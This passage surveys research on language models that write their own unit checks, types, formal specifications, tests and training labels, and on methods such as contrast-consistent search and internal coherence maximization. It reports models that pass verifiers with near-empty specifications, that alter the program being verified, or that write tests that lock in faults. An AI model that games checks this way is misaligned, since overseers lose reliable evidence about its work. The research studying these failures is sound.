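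Toh and colleagues then removed the units and assertions from the best model's failed programs and ran them again. The programs now gave the right answer on 8.0% of problems with several units and 2.3% of problems with one, or about 62 of the 1,319 problems. Running all the programs without enforcing the unit checks would therefore have given an accuracy of about 73%, slightly higher than without units. The comparison is rough because the training sets differed, but it suggests that enforcing the checks lowered accuracy more than writing the units did.

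The models also wrote the checks, since they chose which units each assertion compared. Even one of the researchers' handwritten examples, which subtracts Lana's marbles from Markus's, has a faulty assertion that compares the result's unit with itself and never checks the unit of Markus's marbles. The models were much weaker than today's, and a current model would presumably make fewer labelling mistakes.

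### What unit checks add to physics derivations

Grade-school problems contain few real units, so physics should be a better test. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model extracts the given quantities and their units from the question, and its extraction is fully correct in 95.2% of cases. A different model writes the solution, so the solving model doesn't choose the starting units, though both models could misread the same question. A program then recomputes each step and rejects it if the arithmetic or the units are wrong, and a trained scoring model ranks the remaining steps.

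When the system chose the best of eight solutions, adding the program raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 47.8% to 51.5%. Units seldom matter in maths competitions, so the gain probably came mainly from catching arithmetic mistakes. The program added 3.6 points on science problems. Zi and colleagues infer that models' failures in physics come largely from "structural and dimensional breakdowns", such as incorrect unit conversions. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't test the unit check without the arithmetic check.

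They also show how easily wrong steps pass both checks. To train the scoring model, they made 140,000 wrong steps from correct ones. In each, they either replaced a variable with another that had the same unit, such as the final velocity for the initial one, or substituted a different formula from the same field. A program then recalculated the result, so the altered step was consistent but wrong.

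Recent models seem to make few unit errors for a check to catch. In *EngTrace* (2025), experts read 137 wrong answers to engineering problems from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and found unit and dimension errors "nearly absent". In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) sorted 100 wrong or partly right answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to olympiad physics problems. In 30, the model had answered a neighbouring part of the question, and in 22 it had used the wrong physics. A unit check might catch some of the wrong physics, but an answer to the wrong part of a question can have consistent units. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed-matter physics, nevertheless recommends building dimension checks into the way models generate derivations. These checks take little compute, so they may be worthwhile even if they rarely find an error.

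Having a model check its own answers is a looser alternative. Dip and colleagues told their small model to test each of its GSM8K answers in at least two ways, which could include checking units. Accuracy stayed at 93.4% because the model corrected some wrong answers but made as many right ones wrong. The total text it processed more than doubled.

Consistency can also serve as a reward in training, where a false acceptance can reinforce an error. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems by having it attempt each problem 16 times and reinforcing the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the reward depends only on the final answer and all 16 attempts are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If consistent units also earn partial credit, training reinforces the wrong attempts whose units are consistent.

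Yang compared a reward for the final answer alone with one that added credit for formatting, units, well-formed algebra and conservation laws. The model trained with the answer-only reward scored 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 points higher on three benchmarks with open-ended questions, and 0.7 points lower on a fourth. The comparison used one training run for each reward and didn't isolate the effect of credit for units. Still, Yang found that the model's recurring failures before training included "dimensionally-consistent but answer-wrong shortcuts", which credit for units could reinforce.

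*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) describes an experiment in which each problem came with its correct unit as a reference label. A judge model gave credit for matching the unit, as well as for the answer, the physical principle and the reasoning. One model reached 17.8% accuracy with this reward, compared with 18.3% with a reward for only the answer and its format. Another reached 4.9%, compared with 8.5%. Units made up only a tenth of the reward, so the experiment shows little about their particular effect, but the extra criteria together brought no benefit, even with correct reference labels.

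*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) goes further towards self-annotation. A model writes down the physical situation, and a program rewards it if its later reasoning is consistent with that description, whether or not the final answer is right. The program uses 147 templates for physical laws, which provide an independent check because the model didn't write them. But the templates can't establish that the model described the right situation. If the problem mentioned friction and the model described a frictionless slope, it could still reason consistently from there, and the templates wouldn't catch the mistake.

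A reviewer may do better without seeing the derivation. *MedPhysBench* (2026) planted 150 errors in medical physics calculations. Only 14 were unit slips, while 44 were missing factors, many of them pure numbers such as π, whose absence would not show up in unit labels. Given the full worksheets, the language model GPT-6 Luna missed 11 of the 44 missing factors but only 3 of 58 other errors in formulas or quantities. The model was also tested on 143 of the planted errors with only the final result. It detected 98.6% of them, compared with 89.5% when it saw the worksheet. One likely reason is that a reviewer with only the result has to work out the answer independently, whereas a reviewer with the worksheet can accept each line that looks plausible.

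## Experiments in which a model writes the types, specifications or tests for its own code

A type checker, a program verifier or a test run can show whether a model's annotations agree with a program. To judge whether the annotations are right, researchers also need an outside standard, such as the types the original developers wrote or a correct version of the program. Most experiments with such a standard use programs written by people. In these experiments the model can copy a mistake in the code, but it can't repeat a mistake it made when writing the code. They may therefore understate the risk that wrong annotations pass the check when a model annotates its own code.

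### Types and the catch-all label

In *TYPYBENCH*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the types from 50 Python projects and asked nine language models to restore them. They counted the errors that mypy, a Python type checker, reported for the new types. They also measured how similar the new types were to the developers' own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two types are similar if they support mostly the same operations, so labelling a whole number as a decimal number scores 0.6, and labelling it as text scores 0.06.

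| Who wrote the types | Type errors per project | Similarity to the developers' types | Labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 142 | 1 (by definition) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 127 | 0.79 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 366 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 188 | 0.36 | 51% |

Llama-3-8B ranked second of the nine models on errors but was by far the worst on similarity to the developers' types. It left out half of the labels, and a missing label can't conflict with anything. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, filled in more labels and came closer to the developers' types, but it caused more than twice as many errors.

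The models normally saw one file at a time. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the files of three small projects at once, the errors fell from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4, and from 6 to 0. Similarity rose in the first project but fell from 0.86 to 0.60 in the second and from 0.92 to 0.70 in the third. The third project's types therefore got worse even though its errors disappeared. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o struggled to write out the labels for a whole project in the right format. If so, missing labels may again explain part of the drop in errors.

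Python treats a missing label as `Any`, a catch-all type that programmers can also write explicitly. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, calls the same type `any`. The checker allows every operation on a value of this type and accepts it wherever another type is required. If every label in a program is `any`, the checker has almost nothing to report, just as a unit checker has nothing to report when every quantity is dimensionless. Programmers sometimes use `any` to silence type errors.

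Sometimes `any` is the right label. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (Yee and Guha, 2023) gives the example of a function that returns `x + x`. The program calls it with the number 1, which returns 2, and with the text "a", which returns "aa". Only `any` allows both calls. But if the programmer meant the function only for numbers, the second call is a mistake that the type checker would catch with `number` and miss with `any`.

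Yee and Guha had three early models add types to 513 JavaScript packages. With the best of them, only 21% of whole packages passed the type checker, so they also counted individual files. Where handwritten types existed, they compared the models' types with those:

| Model | Files without type errors | Labels that match the handwritten ones | Catch-all labels in error-free files |
|---|---|---|---|
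| InCoder | 69% | 27% | about 40% |
| DeepTyper | 43% | 32% | about 60% |
| LambdaNet | 25% | 42% | about 25% |

The model with the most error-free files had the least accurate labels, and the model with the fewest such files had the most accurate labels. The comparison is rough because InCoder labelled only function arguments, which gave it fewer chances to cause an error, and because each accuracy figure comes from fewer than 400 labels.

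Specific labels can also be wrong and still pass the checker. One package exports a function that takes another function as its argument and raises an error if it receives anything else. LambdaNet labelled the argument as text. The checker then treated the useful part of the code as unreachable and reported no errors. A programmer who followed the label and passed text would get an error on every call.

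### A sorting specification that accepts a broken function

A formal specification usually has a *precondition*, which the input must meet, and a *postcondition*, which the result must meet. A verifier tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition leads to a result meeting the postcondition.

Suppose a model writes a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a postcondition that requires the result to be as long as the input, with no number smaller than the one before it.

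$$\mathrm{length}(\mathit{out})=\mathrm{length}(\mathit{in}), \qquad \mathit{out}_i \le \mathit{out}_{i+1}$$

A correct sorting function meets this postcondition, but so does a broken one that fills the whole list with its smallest number, turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. A verifier could prove the specification for either function. The specification lacks the condition that the result must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The expert-written reference specification for a similar sorting task in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* includes this condition.

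Researchers measure how strong an annotation is by planting known faults and counting how many it rejects. For the input [3, 1, 2], we could plant four wrong results: [3, 1, 2] itself, [1, 2], [1, 1, 1] and [1, 2, 4].

| Postcondition | Accepts the right result, [1, 2, 3] | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| no requirement | yes | 0 of 4 |
| in order | yes | 1 of 4 |
| in order, same length as the input | yes | 2 of 4 |
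| in order, same numbers the same number of times | yes | 4 of 4 |
| same length, every number equal to the smallest in the input | no | 3 of 4 |

The postcondition in the bottom row describes the broken function exactly, yet it rejects three of the planted faults, more than the model's original postcondition does. The number of rejected faults measures how much an annotation rules out, but not whether it rules out the right things. To establish that, researchers need an anchor, so they also have to check that the annotation accepts correct results that come from somewhere other than the function under test. If someone took the broken function's output, [1, 1, 1], as the correct result and planted changes in it, such as [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1], the bottom row's postcondition would get a perfect score and the correct one would fail.

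Researchers can also put faults into the program instead of the results. The verifier then checks the specification against each altered version, called a *mutant*. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a Java method swaps the case of a letter. A model's specification required a lowercase letter to become a capital but not the matching one, so it allowed "a" to become "Q". Verification failed for 36% of the 33 mutants, compared with 94% under an exact specification. No specification could reach 100%, because two mutants behaved just like the original method. Even an empty specification, which rejects nothing, scored 9% because the verifier sometimes failed for unrelated reasons.

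Misu and colleagues therefore plant wrong results, and count a result as rejected only when the verifier can prove that the specification excludes it.

### Specifications that pass and require little

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier. Six language models had written about 95% of them, and two older tools had written the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those had no annotations of any kind. In 5.6%, the model had changed the program itself, usually the method body, so the verifier had checked a different program from the one in the task.

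The researchers counted all of these as failures and tested the rest on right and wrong results. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted at least three quarters of the right results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. This figure is approximate, because two human raters agreed with the automatic verdict on 67 of 100 specifications. It also depends heavily on the prompts. About a third of the verified specifications had no postcondition with two of the prompting methods, compared with fewer than 3% with another.

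Preconditions can make a specification empty in a less obvious way. Houdini, one of the older tools, starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. On one benchmark it had the highest pass rate, 94%, but only 2% of its specifications met the standard for right and wrong results. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini never deletes one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, no valid input met the precondition, so the proof of correctness applied to no valid input.

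Recent coding agents do better, but a large gap remains. On 120 Java tasks, OpenAI's Codex wrote specifications that passed the verifier for 74% of tasks but met the standard for only 25%. Misu and colleagues then gave Codex scores for how well its drafts handled right and wrong results. The pass rate fell to 69%, but the share that met the standard, measured on results withheld from Codex, rose to 41%. The scores came from a correct reference program, which a model writing new code wouldn't have.

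Models also write weak checks inside programs. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which accepts every program that reaches it because no list has a negative length. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.89 for writing assertions that could run, 0.63 for assertions that held in correct programs, and 0.26 for rejecting faulty variants.

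Good specifications can fail a benchmark because the proofs it requires are too hard to complete. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, a specification passed if there was a formal proof that it accepted each right result, an average of about 756 per task, and the model judging it couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model passed on 28% of 164 tasks and the worst on 1%. But even for specifications written by experts, the best prover completed all the proofs for right results on only 30% of tasks, so the difficulty of the proofs may account for most of the best model's failures.

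*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions, but only 31% of their attempts passed the verifier. VeriFast needs many auxiliary annotations to complete a proof, and a model can get those wrong while specifying the intended behaviour correctly.

### Specifications copied from the code

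One way to make a difficult proof easier is to copy the program into the specification. Wang and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 500 correct C programs and varied what the models could see. 22.7% of the specifications passed the verifier when the models saw only the program, 18.5% when they also saw the task description, and 9.3% when they saw the description and the function's name, inputs and output type, but not the rest of the program.

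One task shows why the description lowered the pass rate. The task is to count the cells in the *n*th of a series of diamond shapes on a grid, each made by adding a layer of cells around the previous one. The program correctly returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the description, it defined the count layer by layer, and the verifier couldn't prove that this matched the formula.

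The second specification is much more useful because it could expose a wrong formula. If the program had ended in "+ 2", a postcondition copied from it would also have passed. Choosing specifications by whether they pass the verifier therefore favours copied ones.

The same tension appeared when the models could revise their specifications in response to the verifier's messages. When the programs were correct, revision raised the number of GPT-5.5's passing specifications from 110 to 166. When the programs were wrong, a specification succeeded if it matched the task and exposed the mistake, and GPT-5.5's successes fell slightly with revision, from 256 to 251. The other two models improved on wrong programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the program is wrong, the messages can lead a model to fit its specification to the program instead of the task.

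A failed check was also weak evidence that the specification had caught the mistake. Without revision, 1,545 well-formed specifications of wrong programs failed verification. The researchers' automatic procedure classified 676 of these specifications as faithful to the task and 368 as wrong, but couldn't classify the other 501.

### Comparing code, specification and description

In proof-carrying code, the receiver sets the policy, but when a model writes the specification, there has to be another way to check that the specification matches the task. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checked the code, the formal specification and a plain-language description of the program against one another.

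A program must pass six checks. First, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks that the code meets the specification. GPT-4 then performs five reconstructions. It writes new code from the specification alone, and the system runs the old and new code on five inputs to see whether the results match. It writes a new specification from the description alone, and Dafny must prove it equivalent to the old one. The other three reconstructions produce code from the description, a description from the code, and a description from the specification. GPT-4 judges whether two descriptions match.

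Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 correct textbook programs and 240 faulty variants. It accepted 45 of the correct programs (75%) and none of the faulty ones. When each check had ten chances to succeed, it accepted 52 correct ones (87%) and still no faulty ones. The code in every faulty variant met its specification by design, so Dafny alone would have accepted all 240.

Much of the checks' success in catching errors depended on the description. In 60 of the variants, only the specification was wrong, because the researchers had weakened it. Writing new code from the weakened specification exposed 26 of these errors, and only 16 when the check had ten chances. GPT-4 may have inferred what the program was for. A model given "in order, same length", for example, will probably write a correct sorting function. Writing a new specification from the description exposed all 60 errors.

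When the researchers weakened the description along with the specification, that check caught only 30 of 60 variants with ten chances, although each variant still failed at least one of the six. They didn't test programs with mistakes in all three parts, reasoning that such a program would either make no sense or, if the parts agreed, be a correct version of a different program. But a model that misreads a request and then writes all three parts could produce a correct version of the wrong program. The method is much safer when the person who wants the program writes the description, because the other two parts are then checked against it.

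In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the specification from a human-written description. With 20 attempts per program, it produced at least one correct answer for 41 of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of these and never accepted a wrong one. This is good evidence that checks against a human-written description can make code reliable when a model also writes the specification, though only for short programs with precise descriptions.

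### Formal statements that mistranslate the mathematics

A proof checker can't confirm that a model has translated a theorem faithfully into a formal language. One way to check the translation is to have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. This check resembles Clover's reconstructions and can miss errors.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an example from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work. The formal statement concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. Its back-translation seemed faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other. One was about the completeness of the list of zeros and the other was about their order. Each hypothesis may have looked reasonable when translated separately.

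Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem worthless, because every conclusion follows from them. For example, "if *n* is a whole number greater than 3 and less than 4, then *n* is even" has a valid proof, and so does the same statement with "odd" in place of "even".

After this case, the project added a *vacuity check*, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The theorem then loses its verified status.

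The check examines one proof, so it can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. It also can't detect a mistranslation whose hypotheses are consistent. If the original theorem covers all whole numbers and the formal version covers only positive ones, the formal theorem is weaker than the original, but it is true and its proof depends on the conclusion.

### Tests that copy faulty behaviour

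A test needs an expected result, which a model can base on what the code does or on what it should do. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was given code and classified proposed expected results as correct or incorrect. It was less likely to accept a correct result when the code was faulty. In one case it rejected the largest possible integer as the expected result, with the explanation that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

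Konstantinou and colleagues also varied what the models were given in their study of tests written before and after faulty code. Adding the task description to the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Removing the code and leaving the description raised it by a further 13.2 points. The description apparently had little influence when the code was also present. Even deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions on their own led to better tests than the full description with the code.

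Fault detection stayed well below the level achieved with the description alone, even when the model was asked to reason first, summarise the code or question its own tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own tests and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults.

The likely cause is wrong expected results. Tests written from the description alone found more faults, even though they were often less likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ. *Coverage*, the share of the code's lines that tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it didn't reveal this difference because it was above 95% for both kinds of test. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that its evidence linking coverage to bug detection comes from tests that models wrote for bug-free code.

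To study faulty code in larger projects, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before and after the change, with the fault included, and wrote a test. It never saw the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions:

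| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of 16,416 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| reveals the fault | fails | passes | 3.8% |
| enforces the fault | passes | fails | 15.1% |
| weak | passes | passes | 52.1% |
| invalid | fails | fails | 29.0% |

The share of tests that required the faulty behavior was 8% in Qiskit and 17% in the other two libraries. In SciPy, for example, a planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model's test passed only if the call raised that error, so repairing the code would make the test fail.

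Many test-writing tools keep only tests that pass on the current code, so when the code is faulty, they discard every test that reveals the fault. In this experiment, 22.5% of the tests kept under this rule enforce the fault, and the rest miss it. The faults were small mechanical changes, and the model had little besides the code from which to infer what the developers intended. The rates could therefore differ for a model that tests its own work from a clear request.

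Charoosaei and colleagues also carried the faults and their tests forward through later versions of each project. By the end, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still accepted their fault, and almost all the others had dropped out only because developers had rewritten the faulty code. A developer who repairs such a fault will see a test fail and must work out whether the repair or the test is wrong.

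Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests is an easy precaution. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this on ten real bugs in a Java library, and the five models' expected results agreed with the stated requirement more often than with the program. But a model can also misread a requirement. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests detected at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when their inputs were known to trigger the fault and their expected results were based on an explicit description. The study included only the hardest faults, but the result suggests that better inputs alone wouldn't be enough.

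Models write much better tests once someone has identified the fault. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model saw descriptions of 29 real bugs in Python projects and the changes that fixed them, and its tests detected 20 of the bugs. The projects' existing tests, which people had written without knowing about these bugs, detected 5. Such tests can stop a bug from returning, but only after someone has found it.

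## Experiments on agreement among a model's own labels and answers

Developers train and supervise models with labels that mark which answers are right or which response is better. People usually supply these labels, but they make mistakes, and on some tasks nobody can judge the answers reliably. One alternative is to let a model write the labels and keep those that are most consistent with each other, because true statements never contradict one another and mistakes often do. Nobody checks these labels against a source outside the model, so their accuracy depends on whether the model's mistakes conflict.

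### Voting over repeated samples

The simplest way to use agreement is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Models generate text partly at random, so the answers can differ.

Suppose a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If it has a 70% chance of being right on each question, and the samples are independent, a majority of 15 samples is right 95% of the time. But if it always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, all 15 samples agree on every question. Their agreement then doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a question where each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 15 is right 21% of the time.

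Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat their mistakes. For each question a model had answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested nine models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, voting across samples can therefore correct a smaller share of the remaining errors.

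Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that measures how much the samples vary in meaning scored 0.88 on one model's inconsistent errors in science and 0.46 on its self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, because self-consistent errors are those that don't vary across samples. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For example, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on answers already marked right or wrong. It scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

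Some wrong agreement would probably disappear if the model kept reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which a small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer when asked partway through a maths problem. The model had settled on the wrong value in 24.6% of cases and hadn't yet settled on an answer in 56.7%. The other 18.7% came from the format of the question. Agreement among finished answers is therefore better evidence than agreement among early ones.

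*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined why samples agree on wrong answers. A stable preference for one answer to each question explained essentially all of the wrong agreement for several models with published weights, but only part of it for the GPT-4.1 family.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for consistency in a model's activations instead of its answers. They hoped to find out what a model had learned about a question even when its output was false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

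1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Train a probe that turns each version's activations into a probability that the version is true.

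Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" version and p⁻ for that of the "No" version. Training makes this quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which a probe could achieve by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this by penalising the smaller probability. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

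Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS must have used something other than the answer the model was about to give.

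However, the loss doesn't determine which answers are true. If we swap p⁺ and p⁻ for every question, the loss stays the same and every answer reverses. Burns and colleagues scored both sets of answers and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the sets, in principle, using statements joined by "and". A few trusted answers would also be enough to choose.

### Other features that satisfy the condition

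Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes well beyond reversed answers. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for instance whether it has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe sets p⁺ to *h* and p⁻ to 1 − *h*. The loss is then

$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0$$

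This is the lowest possible loss, but the probe answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers with the same loss. We saw the same problem with units, where replacing metres with feet throughout a program left every equation satisfied.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe in CCS is a simple function of the activations, which may not represent the number of letters in a usable form. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which features the probes found.

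In the first, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two standard ways of grouping data without labels, principal component analysis and k-means, now separated the prompts by the added word. CCS also separated them this way, perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

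The second experiment inserted a more realistic distraction, an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But in the prompt Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, so her opinion was a reasonable guide to the next word. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than an opinion.

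In a third experiment, Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues think better methods than CCS could probably avoid the "Banana" and "Shed" features, but they expect harder cases to remain. A model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different people and groups believe, and those beliefs are often consistent too. Even with more consistency conditions, CCS might be unable to distinguish the truth from a popular and coherent mistake.

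### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for labels that a model can predict from one another as well as labels that don't conflict. It scores a set of labels *D* as

$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

To compute *P*, the method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the others as examples, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as "true" labels on two different answers to the same maths problem. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

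Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Consistency requires one true statement in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Calling the second and fourth statements true fits a single idea, harmlessness, so each label helps predict the other, but calling the first and third true also fits a single idea, harmfulness. Only the model's existing understanding of "harmless" favours the harmlessness labels over the harmfulness labels.

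The number of possible label sets doubles with each example, so the method can't try them all. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more often as the search goes on. It can also correct earlier labels.

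Wen and colleagues then trained models from the Llama family on the labels and measured their accuracy:

| Task | Reference labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
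| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

In the third row, individual crowd workers supplied the reference labels, and a vote among four people decided the test answers. On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the model could do it much better than the people who might have labelled it. ICM brought out almost all of that ability.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM instead of human labels to decide which responses to reward. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. They suspect that the human labels were better for maths and code, where the right answer is clearer.

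In another test, ICM's labels produced better results than reference labels with the same number of random errors added. Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, their mistakes are probably ones the model already tended to make, and training on the labels would reinforce them.

ICM fails when the model has no prominent concept that matches the task. To show this, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than guessing. Labels based on ordinary poetic quality could still be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so they could score highly despite being wrong for this task.

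### Tests of where ICM's accuracy came from

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Their first method was to put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it had.

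Next, they had the model label some examples, enforced consistency among the labels, and used the labelled examples for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without optimising predictability directly. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who was also replicating the work, agreed that consistency seemed to matter much more.

One of ICM's consistency rules also contained outside information. Shrivastava and colleagues report that for questions about misconceptions, the rule required two answers to have the same label exactly when their reference labels were the same. For example, one question asks which city is the biggest in Europe without a national government, and the data contain four wrong answers (London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg). The rule requires all four to have the same label, so if the model recognises that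 Rome is wrong, it will label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. The 90.9% in the table is therefore not a fair measure of what a model can do without trusted labels. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule, so their results on this task have the same problem.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, label accuracy on the response-choosing task rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone would need reference labels to know when to stop the search at its peak.

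Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by around 10 points with reference labels, but most of the simple methods gained nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at the larger size. Their explanation is that a small training set mostly brings out what a model already knows, whereas a large one can teach it something new, which a model's own labels can't easily do.

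Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests for CCS and related methods, replacing ICM with a similar method that needs less compute. In one test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. In another, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

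The methods also assigned too much confidence to answers to questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, hoping that the methods would assign high confidence to the maths and low confidence to the opinions. All of them assigned about the same confidence to both. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may remain "silent" in use, because people turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to compare with.

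Combining several methods helped with some distractions, but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had earlier proposed removing distracting features from CCS by adjusting groups of similar prompts separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, and it didn't change their conclusions.

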